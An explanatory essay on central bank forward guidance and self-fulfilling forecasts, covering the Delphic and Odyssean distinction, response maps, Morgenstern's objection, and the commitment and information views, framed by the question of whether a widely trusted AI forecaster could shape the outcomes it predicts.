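# Central bank forward guidance and what it suggests about a dominant AI forecaster

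## How a published forecast can change the economy it describes

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statements about the likely future path of its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the rate-setting body of the Federal Reserve, chooses a target range for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. On 28 October 2026 it kept that range at 3¾ to 4 percent, according to the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Hardly anyone outside a bank borrows at this rate. A family with a mortgage or a company that sells ten-year bonds pays a longer-term rate, which depends partly on today's policy rate and partly on where investors expect it to be over the life of the loan. So a central bank can change what people pay to borrow by changing what investors expect it to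 do.

Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, recalled in a June 2025 speech that fifty years earlier most central bankers thought monetary policy worked by surprising markets. Before the early 2000s central banks rarely published forecasts. Almost all now do, partly to account for their decisions and partly to guide investors, and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand also publish the path they expect for their own policy rates. But Daly (2026) reported in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh* that the FOMC removed forward guidance from its June 2026 statement, the first under its new chairman.

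*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) contrasts weather forecasts with forecasts that influence what they predict. People use a weather forecast to decide whether to go hiking or evacuate a town, but their decisions don't change the weather. A central bank uses its inflation forecast when it sets interest rates, and those rates affect inflation. Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Decades of evidence from central banks on how strong this effect is and where it comes from can help in judging whether a forecaster that doesn't set interest rates, such as an AI system that most people trust, could have it too.

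### From an expected rate to spending and prices

Suppose an investor has $100 to lend to the government for two years. She can buy a two-year bond, or she can buy a one-year bond and replace it with another when it matures. If investors expect one-year rates of 4% both this year and next, the two-year bond will also yield about 4%, because otherwise they would all prefer one option to the other. Then the central bank gives guidance that convinces investors that next year's rate will be 3%. Two one-year bonds in a row would now turn $100 into about $107.12 (100 × 1.04 × 1.03), while a two-year bond at the old yield would turn it into $108.16. Investors buy the two-year bond, pushing up its price until it yields about 3.5%, the average of 4% and 3%. If the bond pays $100 at the end of the two years, its price rises from about $92.46 to about $93.35 before the central bank has changed any of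 the rates it sets.

Actual yields also contain a premium for tying money up, so the average is only an approximation. But investors do respond to wording alone. On 28 January 2004 the FOMC left its policy rate unchanged but replaced a phrase about keeping policy loose for "a considerable period" with one about being "patient" before tightening. Traders concluded that rate rises would come sooner. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) describes and extends an event study by Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson, which measured how prices changed in 30- and 60-minute windows around FOMC statements up to the end of 2004. The January 2004 episode is the largest of its kind in that study. Of the movement in five- and ten-year government yields that the statements could explain, 75 to 90 percent came from changes in the expected path of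 the policy rate, and the rest from surprises about the current rate.

The later steps take longer and are harder to observe. Lenders set rates on mortgages and business loans partly based on government yields, so those rates tend to follow. Suppose a company expects a new warehouse to return 3.8% a year. It would lose money if it borrowed at 4%, but at 3.5% it would make a small profit, so it goes ahead. It hires builders, who spend their wages, and the shops where they spend them may hire too. Once workers and materials become scarce, wages and prices rise faster.

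Higher rates have the opposite effect. Warsh reported in October 2026 that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since the committee acted in September, "much as we would expect." The spending figures he cited were for the third quarter, which was too early to tell whether those businesses and households had cut back.

Expected rates matter most when the policy rate is at its lower bound, the level near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut it. The bank can still try to lower the rates that investors expect for later years.

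### Forecasts and promises

A central bank can forecast its own policy rate as well as economic outcomes such as inflation. If it forecasts that the rate will be 3% next year, it is predicting its own conduct, which depends on the economy and on its policy rule, the usual way it sets the rate in response to inflation, employment and other conditions. The FOMC has published such projections since 2012 in a chart known as the dot plot. A promise to keep the rate at 3% goes further than a forecast because it restricts what the bank may do if the economy turns out differently than expected.

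A forecast and a promise bind a central bank differently when inflation isn't what it expected. A bank's policy rule might call for a rate of 3% when inflation is 2%, and 4% when inflation is 3%. The bank expects inflation of 2%, so it forecasts a rate of 3%. If inflation comes in at 3% instead, the bank raises its rate to 4%. Its forecast was wrong, but it has broken no commitment. If it had promised 3% regardless of inflation, it would have to hold the rate one percentage point below the level its rule calls for.

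Campbell and colleagues gave these two kinds of guidance the names that economists still use. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the FOMC to depart from its policy rule later. It is named after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison fits because the policy rule describes what the committee prefers to do, so it will later want to break its promise. All other guidance is Delphic, named after the oracle at Delphi. It forecasts the economy and the committee's usual response without making a commitment.

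It is seldom clear whether a real statement is a promise or a forecast. In January 2012 the FOMC announced that it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014." This could have been a promise to keep rates low after the recovery had taken hold, or a forecast that the recovery would be slow. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, was attending FOMC meetings at the time as president of the Chicago Fed, yet the paper still treats the question as one for outside researchers to settle from public data. A promise would give the company with the warehouse a reason to build, because borrowing would stay cheap even after customers returned. If the statement was a forecast, the loan would still be cheaper, but the committee would also be expecting a long slump, and the company might reasonably shelve the project.

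Campbell and colleagues also distinguish revealing guidance, from which investors learn something, from confirming guidance, which repeats what they already believed. Odyssean guidance is always revealing by their definition. Delphic guidance is revealing if investors think the FOMC knows more about the economy than they do, and confirming if it adds nothing to what they know. A central bank's forecast can therefore match market expectations perfectly without having influenced them. The short windows of an event study help distinguish revealing from confirming guidance, because other economic news stays almost fixed for half an hour and a statement that only confirms should not move prices. They do not help separate Delphic from Odyssean guidance, since both can move yields within minutes.

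### The response map

A simple formula makes it easier to reason about influence. Let q be the baseline probability of some event, the probability it would have if nobody published a forecast. Let p be the published forecast, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the forecast's influence. The probability after publication is then

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q.

The function f is the response map. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses this form and calls it "drift" because the true probability drifts towards the forecast. One of Chan's examples is inflation. People who read that prices are about to rise may buy early, and their purchases push prices up.

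Suppose the baseline probability of a recession is 30% and a forecaster publishes 50%.

| Influence (α) | Resulting probability | Gap between forecast and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.4 | 38% | 12 points |
| 0.9 | 48% | 2 points |
| 1 | 50% | 0 points |

The forecaster misjudges the baseline by 20 points in every row. But with an influence of 0.9, the forecast looks nearly right afterwards, which makes an influential forecaster hard to score.

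A forecast p is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, or f(p) = p. In this formula, the gap between forecast and result is (1 − α)(p − q). If α is below 1, the gap is zero only when p equals the baseline q, so the baseline is the only self-consistent forecast. If α equals 1, the gap is zero for every p, so every forecast is self-consistent.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It implies that publishing the baseline changes nothing, which is plausible for confirming guidance but much less plausible for revealing guidance. If the public thought a recession had a 5% chance and a trusted bank publishes an honest estimate of 30%, firms will probably change their plans, and 30% may no longer be accurate. In the formula, forecasts can also only pull events towards them, but some forecasts push events away. Economists debated that possibility long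 before anyone wrote down a response map.

### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that people would act on any economic forecast with enough authority to be believed, and that their actions would make it false. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes him as writing that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, and he thought the problem got worse with more than two people.

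The reply came a quarter of a century later, in two papers published in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that might draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. All three accepted that people react to forecasts, but argued that a forecaster can take the reaction into account and publish a number that will be right once people have reacted.

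Whether such a number exists depends on the response map. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the argument as a graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The result cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at any such point comes true. For cases with many variables, the 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to higher dimensions.

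An election shows how this works when the forecast is partly self-defeating. Chan's second formula, called "reversion", has confident forecasts pull the result back towards 50%, for instance because supporters of a sure winner stay at home. The formula is f(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)q, where p is the published forecast, q is the baseline chance, and s = 4(p − 0.5)² measures how confident the forecast is. Suppose a candidate's baseline chance of winning is 80%. If a pollster publishes that figure, the chance falls to about 69%, and the forecast is wrong for the reason Morgenstern gave. The forecast would be correct if the pollster published 73.4%, because the chance would then fall to the same number.

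This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility as a matter of logic, but a good part of his case still holds in practice. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded only that if someone can make a correct private prediction, one that nobody else hears, then a correct public prediction is possible too (reprinted in Rochberg, 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*). They did not address whether correct private predictions are possible. The forecaster also has to know the response map, including how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that each degree of belief gives a different self-consistent number, so the correct forecast may exist without any forecaster finding it.

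The curve may also have a gap. Suppose a government will rescue a struggling bank only if the published probability of failure reaches 50%, and that the chance of failure is 10% with a rescue and 70% without one. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any figure of 50% or more triggers a rescue that lowers the chance to 10%, and any smaller figure leaves it at 70%. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, a 2023 paper, cites the objection that real social reactions are not continuous and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. That seems too strong for a large population, where people act at different thresholds and the jumps average out, but it has force wherever one government or central bank does most of the reacting. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a different problem in a model of markets under uncertainty, where a statistically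 correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

There may be several self-consistent forecasts. Consider a bank whose depositors each want to withdraw their money if they think the others will, and suppose the response map for its failure is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 10% calms depositors and lowers the chance of failure to 2.8%, while a forecast of 90% frightens them and raises the chance to 97.2%. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all self-consistent. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome in private. Economists in the 1980s studied related cases as "sunspot" equilibria, in which people act on a signal with no economic content because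 they expect others to act on it.

Only one forecast is self-consistent if raising the forecast by a point always raises the result by less than a point. The drift formula meets this condition whenever α is below 1, but the depositor example does not, because near 50% each extra point in the forecast adds about a point and a half to the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a comparable condition for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on data the models' predictions have altered. Retraining settles on a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough to the model.

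A self-consistent forecast can still be harmful to publish. A forecast that the bank will certainly survive would prove exactly right, and so would a forecast that it will certainly fail, but the second would destroy the bank. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one over the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a stable model need not be the most accurate one available. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model shapes never contradict it.

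### Four explanations of influence

The Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had dismissed, was an early example of a trusted forecaster with no interest rate to set. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominquez retells a story that James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the service noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in business conditions to justify this, and he feared that a gloomy forecast from so influential a service could itself do harm. This third-hand story is evidence only of what Crum feared. Whether he was right depends on why people respond to forecasts, and the literature on central banks contains four explanations.

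One explanation is that people respond to guidance because the central bank controls the interest rate and can commit to a future course. If this is the full explanation, Crum had little reason to worry about the Harvard service's forecasts, because the service set no rate and could not make such a commitment. The same would be true of any other forecaster that does not set rates, however accurate it is.

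Forward guidance may also work by conveying information. On this view, people respond because they think the bank knows something about the economy that they do not. A forecaster could have the same effect without setting interest rates, as long as its readers thought it knew more than they did. The effect should be largest where readers know least. Businesses that believed the Harvard charts would have cut back in 1929, whether or not the charts were correct.

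A forecast can coordinate people's behavior even if the forecaster knows no more than they do, as long as everyone sees the same forecast and knows that everyone else has seen it. A manufacturer, for example, might cut orders because it expects its customers to cut theirs. Influence would then depend on the size of the shared audience, and a forecaster that most people consulted could have a great deal of influence.

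The last view is that a forecast's influence is small and easily lost, because most households and firms ignore central banks, and those who follow them soon stop believing one that is often wrong. On this view, a trusted forecaster that doesn't set interest rates would influence only the few people who follow it closely, probably mostly traders, and only while its forecasts stayed accurate.

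## The commitment view: guidance works because the bank controls the rate

A central bank can make its forecast of its own policy rate come true by setting the rate it forecast, whereas its inflation forecast can turn out wrong despite its efforts because millions of firms set their own prices. In the response map, a bank that always keeps its word has an influence of 1 over its own rate, so any path it is willing to carry out is self-consistent. People who borrow or lend for years at a time therefore have reason to pay attention to the rate forecast, even if they think the bank knows no more about the economy than they do.

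Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) worked this argument out in full in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*. In their account, the expected path of the policy rate affects long-term borrowing costs, exchange rates and other asset prices. A central bank is clearly able to set future short-term rates, so people who don't believe its promise must doubt that it is willing to keep it.

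They were writing about Japan, where the policy rate had been close to zero for most of four years. The country's monetary base (cash plus the reserves banks hold at the central bank) had more than doubled relative to the economy since the early 1990s, with little visible effect on demand. Their model produces roughly the same result. When the rate is at zero, buying assets with new money changes nothing unless it also changes what people expect the central bank or the government to do later.

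### A promise at the lower bound

The main equation in the model describes spending:

x(t) = E[x(t+1)] − σ(i(t) − E[π(t+1)] − r(t))

Here x is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level. The policy rate is i, inflation is π, and E marks what people expect. The real rate is the policy rate minus expected inflation, and it is the true cost of borrowing. The natural rate, r, is the real rate that would keep output at its normal level, and σ measures how strongly spending reacts to a difference between the two. In this equation, people spend more today if they expect to spend more next quarter or if borrowing is cheap. A second equation makes inflation depend on current output and expected inflation.

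Eggertsson and Woodford suppose that a shock lowers the natural rate from 4% a year to −2%, with a 10% chance each quarter that it recovers. A bank that aims for zero inflation cuts its rate to zero and can go no further. If people expected stable prices, the real rate would be two points too high, and the equation would put output 2.5% below normal with their σ of 0.5. But people expect weak demand to push prices down. When they expect prices to fall by 9% a year, a loan at zero interest has a real interest rate of 9%, so they spend even less and prices fall further. In the full model, output ends up 14% below normal and prices fall by 10% a year.

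The bank can prevent most of this with a promise. Suppose the natural rate stays negative for fifteen quarters. A bank with a zero-inflation target would raise its rate to 4% as soon as the natural rate recovered. Under the best promise in the model, the bank instead keeps its rate at zero for another five quarters. Credit is then too cheap for a recovered economy, so output rises above normal for a while and prices creep up.

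People foresee this boom during the slump, and it changes what they do even though the current policy rate stays the same. Firms that expect higher prices later cut their prices less now, so people expect less deflation and the real rate falls. Households that expect higher incomes during the boom spend some of that income early. Long-term rates fall because they reflect the extra quarters at zero.

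Eggertsson and Woodford measure the damage by adding up squared deviations of inflation and output from their ideal levels, with more weight on nearer quarters. The best promise reduces the damage to 0.036% of what it would be under a zero-inflation target. A permanent 2% inflation target would also keep output at its normal level during the slump, but the damage would still be 32% of that under a zero-inflation target because inflation would continue in every later year.

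### The temptation to break the promise

By the time the natural rate recovers in the fifteenth quarter, the promise has already led firms to hold their prices up and households to spend, and the bank can't undo that by breaking it. Keeping the promise now would only overheat the economy and cause some inflation. The bank would do better by its own standards if it raised the rate to 4% immediately. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in general terms in 1977.

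The public can work this out too. If people expect the bank to raise its rate as soon as the slump ends, the promise has no effect when the bank makes it, and the economy suffers the 14% output gap. So a bank that is free to do what seems best at every moment can end up much worse off than one that must keep its promises.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) is the published version of the paper that introduced the terms Delphic and Odyssean. It points out that Odysseus had a rope to hold him to his plan, while a central bank has only its reputation for accuracy and honesty. Eggertsson and Woodford worry less that the bank will break its promise than that the public cannot tell that the bank intends to keep it. They suggest that the bank target the price level rather than inflation, and do so for years before interest rates reach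 the lower bound. Such a target obliges the bank to make up for any fall in prices with later inflation, so people would expect the right kind of policy in a slump without a special announcement. In their example, a fixed price-level target does nearly as well as the best promise.

The bank could also arrange to lose money if it broke its promise. If it bought long-term bonds at prices justified only by continued low short-term rates, raising rates early would reduce their value. Eggertsson and Woodford argue that such purchases give the bank a reason to keep rates low, but no reason to make sure that prices recover. Investors might then expect low rates only because they expect the slump to continue. The two economists thought this had probably happened in Japan, where ten-year yields were below 1% while prices kept falling. Low long-term yields are therefore weak evidence that investors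 believe the bank's promise.

Charles Evans wanted the FOMC to promise to hold its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%. The inflation condition limits how much inflation the FOMC would have to accept to keep its promise, which should make the promise easier to believe. In simulations with a model built at the Chicago Fed, Campbell, Evans and colleagues found that these conditions, if people believed them, could help limit inflation if households finished paying down their debts sooner than expected.

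### Looking for commitment in interest rates

Guidance affects borrowing costs at the lower bound. Campbell, Evans and colleagues examined 39 Federal Reserve announcements between August 2007 and the end of 2011, excluding the unusual March 2009 announcement of large bond purchases. When an announcement raised the expected path of the policy rate by one percentage point, yields on long-term corporate bonds rose by about 0.6 points, compared with about 0.3 before the crisis. Surprises about the current rate had no clear effect on these yields in the later period, and little if any in the earlier one. These results fit the claim that companies' borrowing costs depend on the expected path, but they don't show whether investors took the announcements as promises or as forecasts.

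To separate the two, the economists first used data from 1996 to mid-2007 to estimate the FOMC's policy rule, or how the committee usually set its rate given its recent rates, inflation and unemployment. They took expected policy rates from futures prices, and expected inflation and unemployment from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 private forecasters.

Suppose the policy rate that investors expect six months ahead falls by 0.5 points during one quarter. Over the same quarter, private forecasters become gloomier about the economy, and under the rule their new forecasts justify a cut of 0.3 points. Investors now expect the bank to depart from the rule by the remaining 0.2 points. In their conference draft, Campbell and colleagues treated this remainder as Odyssean guidance. They reasoned that Delphic guidance can change expected rates only by changing expectations about the economy,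 and the method has already removed those changes.

Investors were good at anticipating the FOMC's departures from its rule. These departures had a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points, and market expectations already reflected about 40% of their variance one quarter ahead and about another 40% two or more quarters ahead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, investors came to expect a rate for the final quarter of the year about 0.85 points lower than the rule and the economic forecasts could explain. In the draft, the economists concluded that the public had at least some experience with Odyssean guidance.

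That conclusion is stronger than the method can support, and the published version is worded more carefully. It describes the remainder as a change in the committee's short-run goals that the FOMC communicates "with or without a credible Odyssean commitment." Investors can predict that the FOMC will depart from the estimated rule even if it hasn't promised to. The remainder may reflect a habit that the rule leaves out. Campbell, Evans and colleagues suggest that the FOMC reacts more strongly to weakness that appears suddenly than to the same weakness foreseen a year earlier. This would also help explain why private forecasts of unemployment tended to fall when investors expected a higher rate than the rule implied, although a pure promise of tighter policy should have raised those forecasts.

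The market reaction is also oddly large. When investors came to expect a rate one point above the rule in the next quarter, two-year and five-year government yields rose by nearly two points. An equal surprise in the current quarter raised the two-year yield by about 1.1 points and the five-year yield by about 0.6. If a promise works only by changing expected short-term rates, a delay of one quarter should make hardly any difference. The economists suspect that their measure also picks up changes in the premium investors demand for holding longer bonds.

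The policy rate never reached its lower bound between 1996 and mid-2007, so the FOMC didn't need a promise like the one in Eggertsson and Woodford's model. The evidence from these years indicates that the committee could make its plans known in advance, which a promise requires, but not that it made a promise.

### The years after the crisis

The FOMC's statements became more specific after its rate reached the lower bound in December 2008. The committee first said it expected very low rates "for some time," then for "an extended period," and in August 2011 "at least through mid-2013." In January 2012 it changed the date to "late 2014," without making clear whether this was a promise. In a speech published by the Chicago Fed (2012), Evans said that if it was, it would be a step towards the policy that Eggertsson and Woodford recommend.

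Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, used a model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened from 2009 to 2014 without any such promises, if the FOMC had followed its pre-crisis rule as closely as the lower bound allowed. In the first years after the crisis, the economy did better in this simulation than in reality, and an earlier draft of the paper called the guidance of those years counterproductive. But from late 2011, after the FOMC had begun to name dates, Odyssean guidance appears to have raised output and brought inflation closer to its target.

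This is probably the best evidence that the FOMC's promises helped the economy, and the timing fits, since a date is easier to check than "an extended period." But it comes from a model that assumes households and firms respond to credible promises about future rates, so it isn't independent evidence that they do. An exercise like this one also counts any expected departure from the pre-crisis rule as guidance. If investors had concluded that the crisis had permanently changed how the FOMC set its rate, some of what was counted as guidance would instead reflect a new rule.

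### Explicit promises are rare

The Bank of Canada came unusually close to an explicit promise. In April 2009 it cut its policy rate to 0.25% and said that, conditional on the outlook for inflation, it expected to hold the rate there until the end of June 2010. Economists generally call this a conditional commitment. If the outlook for inflation worsened, the bank could raise its rate early, which its policy rule would probably have required anyway, whereas Odysseus had ordered his sailors to ignore him if he asked them to untie him. The bank raised the rate on 1 June 2010, about a month before the period ended.

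Sutherland, in *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, looked for commitments in about 30 years of statements from eight central banks, including Canada's. Most studies infer a commitment from how markets reacted, but Sutherland classified the statements by what the banks intended. Only four of the eight had made one. Banks have reason to be wary, because if a promise later looks unwise, they must choose between bad policy and a damaged reputation.

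Sutherland then compared the statements with monthly surveys of private forecasters. When a central bank changed its guidance, forecasters moved their predictions of its policy rate one year ahead by an average of 0.05 percentage points in the intended direction. Canada was one of the five countries where guidance had the most influence. The estimated effect was much larger when a bank made a commitment, as we would expect if the commitment view were right. But there were so few of these cases that the estimate is weak evidence.

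The small average change is surprising if people listen because the bank controls the rate. Central banks usually change their rates in steps of 0.25 points, and new guidance can imply several steps, yet forecasters move their forecasts by an average of only a fifth of one step. They may have seen some of the changes coming, a problem that Sutherland's monthly data reduce but don't remove. They may also have doubted that the bank would follow through, or paid little attention even though the bank's control over the rate gave them a reason to listen.

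### The forward guidance puzzle

A different, theoretical difficulty is that promises are far too powerful in the standard model. In the spending equation, with inflation fixed and σ set to 1, if the bank convinces everyone that the real rate, measured per quarter, will be one percentage point below normal in a single quarter five years from now, output in that quarter will be 1% above normal, because people bring spending forward to take advantage of the low rate. In the quarter before, the real rate is normal, so people have no reason to spend less than they expect to spend a quarter later, and output is already 1% above normal. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the announcement.

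Output therefore rises by 1% today whether the cut comes next quarter or in five years. The distant cut adds more output in total, because it keeps output high for five years instead of a few months. If inflation can respond and the bank doesn't raise its rate to offset it, the effect today also grows with the delay, because years of high output raise expected inflation, which lowers the real rate in every quarter before the cut.

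Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson named this problem in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (2023), first circulated in 2012. They used the Blue Chip surveys to measure how private forecasters reacted when the FOMC signalled lower rates. Forecasts of output and inflation rose, but the effects were 28 times smaller for output and 8 times smaller for inflation than standard models imply. In a 2015 draft, Del Negro and colleagues reported that the reaction to a statement depended on what else it contained, and that the average effect was positive after accounting for this.

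Economists have proposed several repairs to the standard model, most of which make people care less about the distant future. In *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited*, McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson (2016) consider households that have no insurance against losing income and can borrow only up to a limit. In the standard model, a household responds to news of low rates in five years by spending more now. In their model, spending more would use up savings the household might need if someone lost a job, so it holds back. A household that has already reached its borrowing limit may be unable to spend more even if it wants to.

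Del Negro and colleagues suggest a "perpetual youth" model, in which people face a constant chance of dying and new people keep arriving. Someone who may not be around for a rate cut has less reason to act on it today. Other economists assume that people plan only a few years ahead, or that they doubt everyone else has understood the announcement. Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023), in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*, represent several such models by multiplying expected future output in the spending equation by a number M, which is 1 in the standard model and can be lower in the others. Again with inflation fixed and σ equal to 1, a one-point cut k quarters from now then raises output today by M^k percent.

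| Value of M | Cut next quarter | Cut in one year | Cut in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0.95 | 0.95% | 0.81% | 0.36% |
| 0.90 | 0.90% | 0.66% | 0.12% |

The values of M below 1 are only illustrations, but they show how quickly a promise's effect can shrink with distance in time. In Eggertsson and Woodford's example, the five extra quarters at zero begin fifteen quarters after the slump does. With M at 0.90, the effect of each extra quarter on spending at the start of the slump would be 14% to 21% of its effect in the original model. The effect would grow as those quarters came closer.

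Adaptive learning is a more radical repair. It assumes that people don't know how the economy works and forecast as a statistician would, by fitting simple equations to past data and updating them as new data arrive. If the bank promises to do something it has never done, those data contain nothing like it, so people who forecast only in this way would ignore the promise until they saw its results. A bank could then influence them only by repeatedly doing what it said it would. This supports Eggertsson and Woodford's advice to follow a target for years before relying on it in a slump.

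Ascari and colleagues give another reason to drop the assumption that people are fully rational. When shocks are large or last long enough, the standard model has no solution, so it can account only for fairly short periods at the lower bound. Japan, the euro area and the United States all had longer periods there.

Many economists still start by assuming that people believe what the central bank announces. For example, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) develops a method for choosing the best path for a policy rate. One version treats the announced path as a credible commitment that changes expectations directly.

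Most of the repairs keep the commitment view's original claim but weaken it. A believable promise of low rates still raises spending, but by much less than the early models implied, and the effect is smallest when the promise concerns the distant future. Under pure adaptive learning, however, the promise has no effect until the bank acts on it. In all of the repairs, the bank still controls its own rate.

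### The test for other forecasters

On this view, a forecaster has influence only if it can make its forecasts come true, or if someone who can is bound to follow them. The Harvard Economic Service met neither condition, and neither would any private institute today that only predicts the policy rate.

An institute would pass if a law required the central bank to set whatever rate the institute published. Its forecasts would be as credible as the law, and investors would ask whether the legislature might repeal it. A central bank that usually takes the institute's advice but is free to refuse it falls in between. Investors would need to know whether the bank would still follow the advice when it preferred a different rate, as it does in the fifteenth quarter of Eggertsson and Woodford's example.

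## The information view: guidance works because the bank is thought to know more

On 15 August 2007 Kenneth Bruce, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial and questioned whether it could cope with a worsening credit crunch. Its shares fell 13% that day. Some investors may have sold only because they expected others to sell, but many presumably thought Bruce had noticed something they had missed. He had no control over Countrywide and could make no promises on its behalf. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised 2018), Nakamura and Steinsson use the episode to argue that a forecaster can change beliefs just by interpreting public information, and that if one analyst can do this for a company, the Federal Reserve might do it for the whole economy.

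On the information view, people treat a central bank's guidance much as those investors treated the downgrade. If the FOMC unexpectedly signals higher rates, a company may conclude that the committee has seen signs of a boom and raise its own sales forecast. Economists call this change in beliefs an information effect. The bank's control over its rate then matters mainly because its decisions reveal what it thinks.

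### The Federal Reserve's forecasting advantage

Before each FOMC meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast in the Greenbook, a document the Fed keeps secret for five years. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared old Greenbooks with commercial forecasts from the same dates. An earlier version, Romer and Romer (1996), *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, describes the tests in detail. It uses Greenbooks from 1965 to 1991 and three sources of commercial forecasts, including the Blue Chip survey.

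Their main test was whether a commercial forecaster would have done better with a copy of the Greenbook. They estimated

actual inflation − commercial forecast = a + b × (Greenbook forecast − commercial forecast).

If b is 0, the Greenbook doesn't help the commercial forecaster. If b is 1, the forecaster should ignore its own forecast and copy the Greenbook. For example, if the forecaster expects inflation of 5% and the Greenbook forecast is 4%, inflation will on average be 4%. For most horizons beyond the current quarter, the estimates of b were close to 1 or above it. The Greenbook would also have improved commercial forecasts of economic growth, although those estimates varied more.

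The Fed sees some statistics a few days early, but this can't explain the advantage, because the Greenbooks were still useful when Romer and Romer compared them with commercial forecasts made a month later. Inside knowledge of future interest rates probably doesn't explain it either, because rates take three or four quarters to have much effect on inflation and the advantage was already clear at one or two. Romer and Romer concluded that the staff were probably better at interpreting data that everyone had, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial firms.

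The Fed's actions revealed some of this knowledge. When the FOMC raised its policy rate by one percentage point, the Greenbook's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about 0.25 points above the commercial forecasts. Commercial forecasters then raised their own inflation forecasts by roughly 0.15 points. Higher rates normally reduce inflation, so without an information effect the forecasts should have fallen. But these estimates are much less precise than those for the forecasting advantage, and many are not statistically significant.

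Later research has found little sign of a large advantage since 1990. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, used data beginning in 1990 and found the Greenbook and the Blue Chip consensus almost equally accurate. Economists disagree about the older data. Bauer and Swanson cite work by Jon Faust, Swanson and Jonathan Wright, who attributed the older results for inflation to the early 1980s, when the Fed under Paul Volcker brought inflation down sharply. But Romer and Romer had already left out October 1979 to December 1984, and their estimates of b stayed around 1.

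Equally accurate forecasters can still learn from each other. If their errors are unrelated, averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error by about 30%, and each forecaster would do best to move halfway towards the other's forecast. Nakamura and Steinsson make a similar point, that information can flow in both directions between the Fed and private forecasters. In practice the gain from averaging is probably smaller, because everyone relies on the same statistics and so tends to make the same mistakes.

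### The target and path factors

The Greenbook is secret while its forecasts are still useful to investors, so they have to infer the Fed's views from its decisions and statements. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005), the event study that includes the January 2004 statement, measures how much those statements move prices. It mainly compares prices ten minutes before an FOMC announcement with prices twenty minutes after.

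The narrow window makes a large difference on some days. On 4 September 1992, a very weak employment report came out at 8:30 a.m., and the FOMC cut its rate by 0.25 points later that morning. The expected policy rate fell by 0.22 points over the whole day, but it didn't move in the half hour around the rate announcement, because investors had already worked out from the employment report that a cut was coming.

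Gürkaynak and colleagues then looked at changes in expected short-term rates over the following year, using 138 announcements from 1990 to 2004. If only the current rate decision mattered, one number per announcement would be enough to describe these changes. A statistical test rejected one number but did not reject two. One is the target factor, the surprise in the current policy rate. The other is the path factor, which covers everything else in the announcement that changes expected rates over the next year without changing the current rate.

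On 28 January 2004, the FOMC changed only its wording, and the target factor was close to zero. But two-year yields rose by 0.20 percentage points in half an hour, and five-year yields by 0.25.

The table gives the average effects of the two factors. The economists scaled the factors so that a one-point increase in either raises the expected short-term rate a year ahead by the same amount, about 0.55 points.

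| Effect of a one-point increase | Target factor | Path factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year yield | +0.48 points | +0.41 points |
| Five-year yield | +0.28 points | +0.37 points |
| Ten-year yield | +0.13 points | +0.28 points |
| S&P 500 share index | −4.3% | −1.0% |

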